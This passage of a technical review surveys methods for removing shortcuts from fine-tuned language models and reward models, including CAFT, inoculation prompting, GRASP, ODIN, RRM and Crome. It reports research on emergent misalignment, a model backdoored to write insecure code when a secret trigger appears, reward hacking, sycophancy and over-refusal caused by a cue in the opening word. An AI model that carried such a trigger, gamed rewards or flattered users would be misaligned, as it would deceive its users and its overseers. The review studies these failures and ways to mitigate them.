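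$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=(I-vv^\top)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h'},$$

which has no component along $v$. The earlier layers gain nothing by writing the persona along $v$, and the layer that reads $h'$ can't learn to use it. After training, the ablation stops and the direction becomes available again, but the model hasn't learned to rely on it more.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report CAFT's results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Of the model's coherent answers to general questions, 4.0% were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.5% after CAFT with principal components and 2.4% after CAFT with autoencoder features. Because the fine-tuning data taught the model to write vulnerable code, task performance is measured by how often it does so for new programming requests. This share rose from 39.9% before fine-tuning to 93.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. CAFT kept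 83% of that increase with principal components and 88% with autoencoder features.

One objection to concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is that it removes the concept itself, when the goal should be to remove only the concept's new association with the task. If the pretrained model needs the concept for the task, CAFT forces it to train without something useful. CAFT also requires someone to know what to look for, which is difficult when the problem is unexpected, as emergent misalignment was.

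### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues' method, inoculation prompting, leaves the training procedure and the responses unchanged. It has three steps:

1. Write a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted property, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
2. Add the prompt to the training examples and fine-tune as usual.
3. Use the model without the prompt.

With the prompt in place, the model already gives Spanish words a high probability, so training teaches it little about Spanish. If the model gives the next word in the training text probability $q$, the gradient on that word's score has size $1-q$. When the prompt raises $q$ from 0.01 to 0.95, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.05. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR analysis, the core feature's gradient shrank because the shortcut already explained most labels, whereas here the shortcut's gradient shrinks because the prompt already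 explains the Spanish.

Tan and colleagues first tested this on correct answers to maths problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 to use Spanish and capitals even on general questions. When a prompt about Spanish was added during training, the model answered general questions in English and still often used capitals, though less than after ordinary fine-tuning. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and never used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and adding the prompt about Spanish to the Spanish half produced a model that answered in French.

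Tan and colleagues got similar results with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in that model the Spanish prompt didn't impair the learning of capitals. But how often the model showed what it had learned depended on the system prompt at test time. After training with the Spanish prompt, it gave capitalised English in 75% of answers when the test prompt included a request to be concise, but in only 35% without one.

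To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when fine-tuning on three datasets: insecure code, unpopular tastes and reward hacks (answers that exploit a flaw in their scoring). The prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. When tested without it, the models still wrote insecure code, expressed unpopular tastes and exploited low-stakes scoring flaws. Results were similar with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning were about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

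A prompt's effect depends on both its meaning and its exact wording. On insecure code, a prompt describing subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that only mentioned writing code did not. Prompts with the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" was much less effective. In another test, a model learned to write insecure code only when a secret trigger appeared in the request. A prompt saying the assistant was malicious only after "an unusual token" prevented most of the resulting misalignment without naming the trigger.

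A two-stage experiment on Qwen2.5-7B supports the explanation that the prompt makes the property less surprising. Tan and colleagues first taught the model that Alice speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, fine-tuning with the same prompt made the model speak German as Bob too. The effect was weaker in a version where Alice wrote in capitals.

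Inoculation doesn't completely stop the model from learning the property. The system prompt "You are evil" easily brought back misaligned answers in the insecure-code model, and even "You write secure code" did so to some extent. Models trained with the educational requests also gave some misaligned answers when Tan and colleagues added "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", although the original model gave none with that sentence. This makes it less likely that models simply learn a harmless educator persona from educational data, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest. The educational context seems to have worked as an inoculation prompt, limiting the misalignment to similar contexts.

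### GRASP

Inoculation needs a description of the unwanted property, and CAFT needs someone to recognise it in the activations. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to find it from the fine-tuning update alone. Their method, GRASP, uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained weights and learns each update $\Delta W$ as the product of two thin matrices. This limits the rank of $\Delta W$, the number of independent directions in it, to 16 or 32 in their experiments. A singular value decomposition separates the update into

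$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $v_i$. Each term responds to direction $v_i$ in a layer's input and writes along $u_i$ in its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. GRASP then works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For every adapted weight matrix, save the top singular vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ of its update, and discard the update.
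3. Fine-tune the pretrained model again, replacing each gradient $G$ with $G-(u_1^\top G\,v_1)\,u_1v_1^\top$.

Under plain gradient descent, the last step keeps $u_1^\top W v_1$ at its pretrained value. The model can still use what it learned along that direction before fine-tuning, but it can't add to it. The AdamW optimiser rescales gradients, so in practice the constraint is only approximate. On the medical data described below, the top direction made up on average 0.718 of the update's length after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 after GRASP.

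The method assumes that the top direction is the persona and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write the gradient of example $i$ as

$$g_i=\alpha_i\,u_Sv_S^\top+\mu_T+\xi_i,$$

where $u_Sv_S^\top$ is the persona's direction, $\mu_T$ is the average task gradient and $\xi_i$ is noise of size at most about $\tau$. They make three assumptions:

- The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only its strength $\alpha_i>0$ varies.
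- The task is complex, so $\mu_T$ spreads about equally over $r_T$ directions. Insecure code, for example, includes many unrelated kinds of flaw.
- The persona is surprising to the pretrained model, so its average strength $\bar\alpha$ is much larger than both $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$ and $\tau/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

They then prove that

$$|u_1\cdot u_S|\,|v_1\cdot v_S|\;\ge\;1-\frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}}-O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt N}\right).$$

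A value of 1 would mean that the top singular vectors match the persona exactly. With many examples, a persona twice as strong as the task, and a task spread over 25 directions, the value is guaranteed to be at least $1-1/5=0.8$. If the task had only one direction, the lower bound would be 0, which is uninformative.

The proof treats $\Delta W$ as a sum of gradients in which the persona's average strength is fixed. In real training, the persona's gradient should shrink as the model learns it, while the harder parts of the task keep producing gradients. A long first fine-tune might therefore make the persona less dominant than the theory assumes.

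GRASP also doesn't distinguish unwanted common properties from intended ones. With the capitalised Spanish answers, the intended lesson could be either the Spanish or the capitals, and the update would be the same. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the top vectors and deciding whether to remove them, which brings back some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

### What GRASP achieved

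The first experiment used 6,000 insecure-code examples and the 32-billion-parameter coding model. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model eight general questions 100 times. The labelled-direction method in the table works exactly like GRASP, except that it finds the persona from answers a judge model has marked as aligned or misaligned. An epoch is one pass through the training data. All figures are percentages.

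| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT, autoencoder | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

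The model trained with GRASP gave no misaligned answers in this test and kept 98% of the task performance of ordinary fine-tuning ($92.3/93.9$), or 97% of the increase over the original model. The test had at most 800 answers, so the true rate of misaligned answers on these questions could still be up to about 0.4%. The 98% compares three epochs of GRASP with about two of ordinary fine-tuning. After two epochs, GRASP's task performance was between those of the two CAFT versions, neither of which had eliminated misalignment. The CAFT figures seem to come from the earlier work rather than from new runs, so other differences in training could affect the comparison.

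Blocking the labelled direction worked after one epoch, but much of the misalignment returned in the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model found new directions for the persona. With GRASP, the misalignment did not return through three epochs, but it could return with any method that blocks a single direction.

The other two experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. One trained it on 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice. The other used 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The table also includes two baselines that ablate the direction GRASP found, one during fine-tuning and the other only when the model is in use.

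| Method | Medical: misaligned answers | Medical: task score, 0–5 | Finance: political lean | Finance: content score, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation in use | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

The medical task score measures how closely the model follows the style of the training data, including its wrong advice. The experiment tests whether GRASP can preserve that behaviour while reducing misalignment on other topics. It did, although misaligned answers fell only from about 22 in 800 to about 4. Ablation at inference time removed slightly more misalignment but lowered the task score and caused 65 refusals. Ablation during fine-tuning had a higher task score than GRASP but did not remove more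 misalignment.

The political lean score runs from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and covers non-financial topics such as healthcare and gun control. GRASP cut the rightward shift from 0.137 to 0.061. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report better financial content, but only relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The original model scored much higher on content and had no drift, so this dataset was a poor choice for teaching financial advice. The experiment is useful mainly because the slant came from real text and appeared in most, but not all, of the examples.

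### Spectral truncation

GRASP blocks the top direction of the update. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, do nearly the opposite. After full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, they keep only the top $k$ directions and delete the rest:

$$\widetilde W=W_{\text{base}}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top .$$

The method requires no further training. It was tested on three language models, with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters, and on four classification tasks. The tasks were CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, and QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. In the last three, the shortcut was the overlap in wording between the two texts.

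Their measure is the group gap, the accuracy on majority groups minus the accuracy on minority groups. They looked for the value of $k$ that reduced this gap most for each pair of model and task while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. The best values kept 5% to 20% of the directions and reduced the gap by 23% to 68% across the twelve pairs. The smallest reduction was for the 1-billion-parameter model on MultiNLI, and the largest was for the 0.5-billion-parameter model on CivilComments.

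In their abstract, Sun and Troitskii claim a reduction of "up to 5×" on CivilComments with this trade-off, but the reported figures don't match. A 68% reduction leaves 32% of the gap, making it about 3.1 times smaller. A fivefold reduction would have to remove 80% of the gap.

The gap can also shrink without the worst group's accuracy improving. The test sets contained equal numbers from each group, so if average accuracy stays level, the majority groups lose about as much as the minority groups gain. Choosing $k$ by the group gap also requires group labels, even though the truncation itself doesn't. Sun and Troitskii appear to report the best $k$ on the same data they used to choose it, which makes the reductions look somewhat larger than a user should expect.

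Sun and Troitskii compared truncation, which keeps the top directions, with keeping the bottom directions or a random selection. On CivilComments, both alternatives lost more accuracy for the same reduction in the gap, so the order of the directions matters. However, the large singular values don't stand out sharply, since roughly 73% to 78% of the directions are needed to account for 90% of the update's squared size. Sun and Troitskii's only evidence that shortcuts lie in the tail is what happens when they remove it. They acknowledge that truncation may work partly by moving the model back towards its less biased original weights.

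In one experiment, Sun and Troitskii added a fixed marker to every negative film review in the training data, so that the marker predicted the label perfectly. On balanced test data, accuracy fell from 88% before fine-tuning to 51% after it, and the group gap rose from about 0 to 83 points. Keeping 5% of the directions restored accuracy to 87% and cut the gap to about 4 points. They describe the marker as the only signal the model could learn. The reviews still expressed sentiment, but the original model could already recognise it, so the marker was probably the main thing left to learn.

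### Is the shortcut at the top or in the tail?

The two methods seem to work only if the shortcut is at opposite ends of the same list of directions, but counting the directions resolves much of this conflict. In the smallest model that Sun and Troitskii used, a typical square weight matrix has 896 rows and columns, so keeping 5% to 20% of the directions means keeping 45 to 180. The LoRA updates in GRASP have only 16 or 32 directions in total, and GRASP blocks one. Sun and Troitskii's truncation would therefore keep a shortcut in the first direction, and the tail directions it removes would have no counterpart in a LoRA update of rank 16.

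LoRA updates have no tail, but this alone doesn't remove the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii trained LoRA models on CivilComments with ranks from 16 to 256, and none both matched full fine-tuning's accuracy and had a clearly smaller gap. The shortcut must therefore fit into a few directions when training allows only a few. Sun and Troitskii suggest that full fine-tuning has room to put strong task patterns in the top directions and weaker patterns in the tail, while LoRA has to combine them.

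How consistently the property appears should matter too. Suppose a property pushes the weights one way with strength $\alpha$ in a share $c$ of the $N$ examples, and the opposite way in the rest. The pushes add up to

$$N(2c-1)\,\alpha .$$

A malicious persona in every example gives a sum of $N\alpha$. A cue that points the right way in 60% of examples and the wrong way in the rest gives only $0.2N\alpha$, so it is likely to rank lower. In the finance data, the neutral documents don't subtract from the sum, so it is still about $0.7N\alpha$, which fits GRASP's partial success there.

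The film-review experiment supports this explanation. The marker was perfectly consistent, and keeping just the top 20% of directions in the smallest model removed only about 24% of the gap. The shortcut was therefore not confined to the tail, even with full fine-tuning. However, this is only one artificial case, and a marker in the input differs from a persona in the response.

The results are therefore compatible, but neither paper tests the explanation directly. Testing it would require truncating a fully fine-tuned insecure-code model and applying GRASP to CivilComments. If the explanation is right, the persona should remain after truncation. GRASP could reduce accuracy on CivilComments, because judging toxicity may be too simple a task to spread over many directions and might itself lie in the top one.

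Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, also study rank, but in a way that doesn't settle this question. Their method, MARLA, corrects the class scores of an existing classifier, mainly ResNet-50 or BERT. It gives held-out examples almost the same weights as automatic feature reweighting does, finds the $k$ directions in which the weighted representations vary most, and learns a correction that can use only those directions:

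$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top h(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ contains the original class scores, the columns of $V_k$ are the chosen directions, and the method trains only $A$. Without group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.1%, compared with 82.0% when the whole last layer could change and 69.1% with standard training. On the CheXpert chest X-rays, the corresponding figures were 75.3%, 56.4% and 41.7%. A low-rank correction can therefore help, probably because it leaves fewer ways to overfit the held-out examples. But Gourabathina and colleagues take their directions from the representation, not from $\Delta W$, so their results don't show where fine-tuning stores a shortcut.

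### Does another training objective help?

All the language-model methods so far train the model to reproduce example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference methods instead learn from judgements about which responses are better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ to the same prompt and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

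where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a fixed earlier version, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. If both responses share a style, its effects partly cancel. If only the preferred response has some irrelevant feature, the loss rewards that feature directly. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only individual responses marked as good or bad.

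*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its nine training sets contain artificial shortcuts, such as an irrelevant date in every correct answer or maths problems whose answers are always between 1 and 5. Each set has two versions, one with the shortcut in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%.

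On questions about a document, supervised fine-tuning was usually about 40% to 48% accurate, compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. DPO and KTO did better on maths. All three methods did badly on most of the tasks with formatting instructions, such as a word limit.

In maths, DPO and KTO were already ahead when only 10% of the examples had the shortcut, so much of their lead may reflect how well each method teaches maths rather than how well it resists the shortcut. The change in accuracy as that share rose to 90% is better evidence of resistance, and it was inconsistent. Accuracy fell sharply when every preferred answer in the shortcut examples was "no answer", but it stayed level or rose in several other cases. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task and shortcut.

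Safety training can also teach a model shortcuts. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images and learn from examples to refuse harmful requests. In VLGuard, a widely used safety training set, a single question word opens more than 80% of the safe questions, while "share" occurs only in unsafe ones. A model can therefore often predict from the first word whether to refuse. After fine-tuning on this data, LLaVA-v1.5-7B sometimes refused a harmless question when its first word was changed to "Share". Small changes in wording could also make it answer requests it should have refused.

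Chen and colleagues propose replacing refusal training with machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. They adapt two existing methods, negative preference optimisation and representation misdirection for unlearning. Neither needs refusals as target responses, so training never links an opening word to a refusal. They report that unlearning reduced the attack success rate by up to 60.27% and unnecessary refusals by more than 84.20%.

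Switching to unlearning doesn't make the training data less skewed. Unlearning still uses a set of unsafe questions and a set of ordinary examples on which it tries to preserve the model's performance. If the two sets tend to open with different words, a model could learn to suppress its knowledge only after certain words. The large drop in unnecessary refusals suggests that this was at most a minor problem in these tests. Rewriting the questions so that each opening word appears equally often in both sets would remove the cue, whichever objective is used.

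## How are shortcuts removed from reward models and tool-using agents?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses as DPO but adds a step. Developers first train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, then train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. If $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, training minimises

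$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so any property that is more common in preferred responses can become a shortcut.

### Why a shortcut matters more in a reward model

A classifier doesn't choose its inputs. A policy writes the responses that the reward model scores, and training pushes it towards whatever scores well. The usual objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting version $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective is

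$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.5 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy writes the longer one $e^5\approx148$ times as often. Yet this bias might hardly change the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs.

Length is the best-studied shortcut. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which people preferred the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs, and reward models amplified this mild preference into a strong correlation between length and reward. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a reward model that picked the right response in 86.8% of pairs when that response was the longer one, but in only 39.3% when it was the shorter one. Worst-group accuracy applies directly here, computed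 over pairs of responses instead of single inputs.

RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, does the same for length and formatting together. It includes each response in three styles, which are short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in Hard pairs. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained from Gemma 2 9B scored 87.6% on Easy pairs, 70.6% on Normal pairs and 42.4% on Hard pairs.

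Agreement with the user is harder to group, because it depends on the prompt as well as the response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plants sycophantic phrases in the data and compares the resulting accuracy with that of a reward model trained on unaltered data. Agreement can also correlate with length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A correction that favours short responses might therefore also favour agreement.

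### ODIN

Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave the reward model two last layers, or heads, on the same representation. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. Their sum has to predict people's preferences, while an extra loss separates them:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q,\text{length})\big|-\rho(r^L,\text{length}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch of responses. The loss pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards perfect correlation. Another term keeps the weight vectors of the two heads perpendicular. After training, the length head is discarded and the policy is trained on $r^Q$ alone.

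The reward model started from Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, and was trained on 22,065 comparisons. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's $\tau$) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But accuracy on pairs where the preferred response was shorter rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing.

These figures imply that the corrected model still preferred the longer response in about 73% of pairs, down from 78%. People preferred it in 66%, and a model that was equally accurate on both kinds of pair would have preferred it in about 56%. The loss may not penalise this preference because it pools responses to different prompts. The pooled correlation can be zero even if the model favours the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

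Training with ODIN improved the policies. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, then had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with Vicuna's. Because GPT-4 also tends to favour long responses, they compared policies at equal average length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's best policies beat the best ones trained on the ordinary reward model, even when those also had a length penalty. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's responses when comparing ones of similar length. Scores on four general benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly.

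### RRM

ODIN corrects only a feature that someone has named and can measure. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, try to correct every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt. For each prompt, they take its own two responses and add the four responses that belong to two other, randomly chosen prompts. The six responses form 15 pairs:

- The original pair keeps its label.
- Eight pairs combine one of the prompt's own responses with a foreign one, and the prompt's own response wins.
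- Six pairs contain two foreign responses and count as ties.

A long, well-formatted response now loses whenever it answers the wrong question. In the eight mixed pairs, the winning and losing sides contain equal numbers of originally preferred and rejected responses, so neither side tends to be longer. If the preferred response is longer in 60% of the original pairs, as in Liu and colleagues' data, it is longer in $(0.6+8\times0.5)/9\approx51\%$ of all nine pairs with a winner. To save computation, they kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong, which still enlarged the data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

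Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

Liu and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-64 selection, in which a language model writes 64 responses and the reward model picks one. They also trained policies by DPO on pairs that the reward model had labelled. The table gives each policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended requests, with and without a statistical adjustment for length.

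| Reward model and use | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best of 64 | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| RRM, best of 64 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN, DPO | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM, DPO | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

RRM made responses much shorter and still raised the unadjusted win rate, whereas ODIN lowered that rate. The ties contributed little. Without them, the DPO policy's length-adjusted win rate was 51.7%, and its score on MT-Bench, another chat test, was 8.44, slightly higher than the 8.31 with them. Most of the benefit seems to come from pairs in which an off-topic response loses.

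In another test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. When they later added the same phrase to randomly chosen candidates, RRM selected those candidates less often than the ordinary reward model did.

RRM has no obvious way to correct for agreement with the user. A response that flatters one user's opinion is off-topic under another prompt, so the pairs RRM adds can't balance agreement between winners and losers. Agreement still predicts the label in the original pairs.

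### Crome

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of shortcut features and Crome as strengthening that of core features. Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced, uses counterfactual examples that a language model writes:

1. The language model lists the properties that determine quality for a given question, such as factual accuracy.
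2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these properties while changing little else. The better version is the preferred one.
3. Srivastava and colleagues attach pairs of answers, both original and edited, to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train on these together with the original data.

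For a tie, the loss is $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)]$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, and it is smallest at $\Delta=0$. The third step matters because an edit for quality can also change style. A clearer answer is often longer, so the edited pairs alone could teach the model that length is good. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither is useful, and the model learns not to score an answer higher for being longer.

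The table compares RewardBench accuracy for reward models that Srivastava and colleagues trained from Gemma 2 9B to compare two responses directly.

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

For reward models that score each response separately, Crome's lead over RRM was smaller, at 2 points, and RRM did better on difficult chat questions. RewardBench is also a weak test of shortcut use, since a model could improve on it just by learning more about quality. A more direct test, reWordBench, alters the inputs in 23 ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23, but most of the sensitivity to wording remained, since Crome's accuracy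 was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties by having a language model rewrite the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. This gave the best results on reWordBench, while ties with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. They prefer unrelated questions because it is difficult to edit style without changing content. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) extends the idea by choosing tied pairs according to how much each would change the reward model's reliance on shortcuts.

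Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome's effect on a policy only through best-of-$N$ selection. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 rated the response selected by Crome higher in 44.8% of cases and the one selected by the ordinary reward model higher in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. They didn't train a policy to maximize Crome's reward, which would have put Crome under more optimization pressure.

### Reweighting the preference pairs

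Wang and colleagues keep the original pairs and change how much each one counts. They sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and calculate, for each training pair $j$ and each RM-Bench split $i$,

$$\chi_{ij}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\ \ell_j-L),$$

where $\phi_i$ is a copy's loss on the split, $\ell_j$ its loss on the pair and $L$ its average training loss. If the copies that fit a pair unusually well also do badly on the Hard split, then giving that pair more weight should raise the Hard loss. Wang and colleagues solve for the weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, then train a new reward model. When a weight comes out negative, as for 5.3% of the pairs, they swap the preferred and rejected responses.

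Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard pairs, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy pairs and by 1.5 points on Normal ones. The model therefore relied less on style but didn't get better at judging content. On chat prompts, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy closed, as Easy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% and Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. Results on code didn't change.

The worst side effect was on sensitive questions that a model should answer, where Easy accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. The incorrect response to these questions is a refusal, which is usually short, so a reward model that has learned to penalize length will often score it higher. Using separate targets for each subject reduced the overall drop in Easy accuracy, but accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, then fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. The RM-Bench results also somewhat overstate the method's performance,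 because Wang and colleagues used the same benchmark to calculate the weights.

Other recent methods edit the reward model's activations during use, without changing its training. Wang and colleagues report that SteerRM, which suppresses autoencoder features for Markdown, raised Hard accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.5 on its best model in the main tests. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts separate sets of neurons for five kinds of bias at once.

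### Does the policy find another shortcut?

Correcting one feature doesn't remove the policy's incentive to raise its score by other means. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with a simple length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the reward

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs for each. Average length fell from 204 tokens without the penalty to 170 with the strongest one. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and this confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right (AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, nor did sycophancy to any significant degree.

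Their explanation is that the length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words. At $\lambda=8$, a ten-token expression of doubt lowers the reward by 0.8 points, and reward models tend to score confident responses higher anyway. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused both changes. It is less clear that overconfidence caused the drop in accuracy. Shorter responses may also leave out reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

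Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length after training. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favoured longer or shorter responses. As with ODIN, the pooled correlation did not reflect the bias within prompts.

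Worst-group accuracy on fixed pairs isn't enough to detect a change of shortcut. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or moves the policy to another shortcut, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. Their proof uses one reward model and four starting policies. The scores on the fixed set are identical, but training has a different outcome for each policy.

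The remedy is to measure the policies themselves. If $\pi$ is the policy from the original reward and $\pi'$ the one from the corrected reward, the relevant quantities are

$$\Delta_j=\mathbb E_{\pi'}[\phi_j]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[\phi_j],\qquad \Delta J=\mathbb E_{\pi'}[R]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[R],$$

where $\phi_j$ is another possible shortcut, such as confidence, and $R$ is the true quality. A clean success has $\Delta J>0$ and every $\Delta_j$ near zero. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to establish this, and none measured confidence in the policy's responses. Even a full report would cover only the features that someone thought to measure.

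### Agents that choose the wrong tool

An agent can learn a shortcut even when its reward is accurate. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from Python. In each run they added one of three cues to all the factual questions: a line that looked like a web-index entry, a "reference" tag, or an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The agent earned a reward only for a correct final answer.

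To test for a shortcut, they gave the agent the same maths problems with and without the cue. The difference in its search rate measures the cue's effect. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school maths problems. The table gives search rates in per cent.

| Cue | Test set | Cue absent | Cue present | Cue present, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
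| Answer tags | GSM8K | 0.0 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
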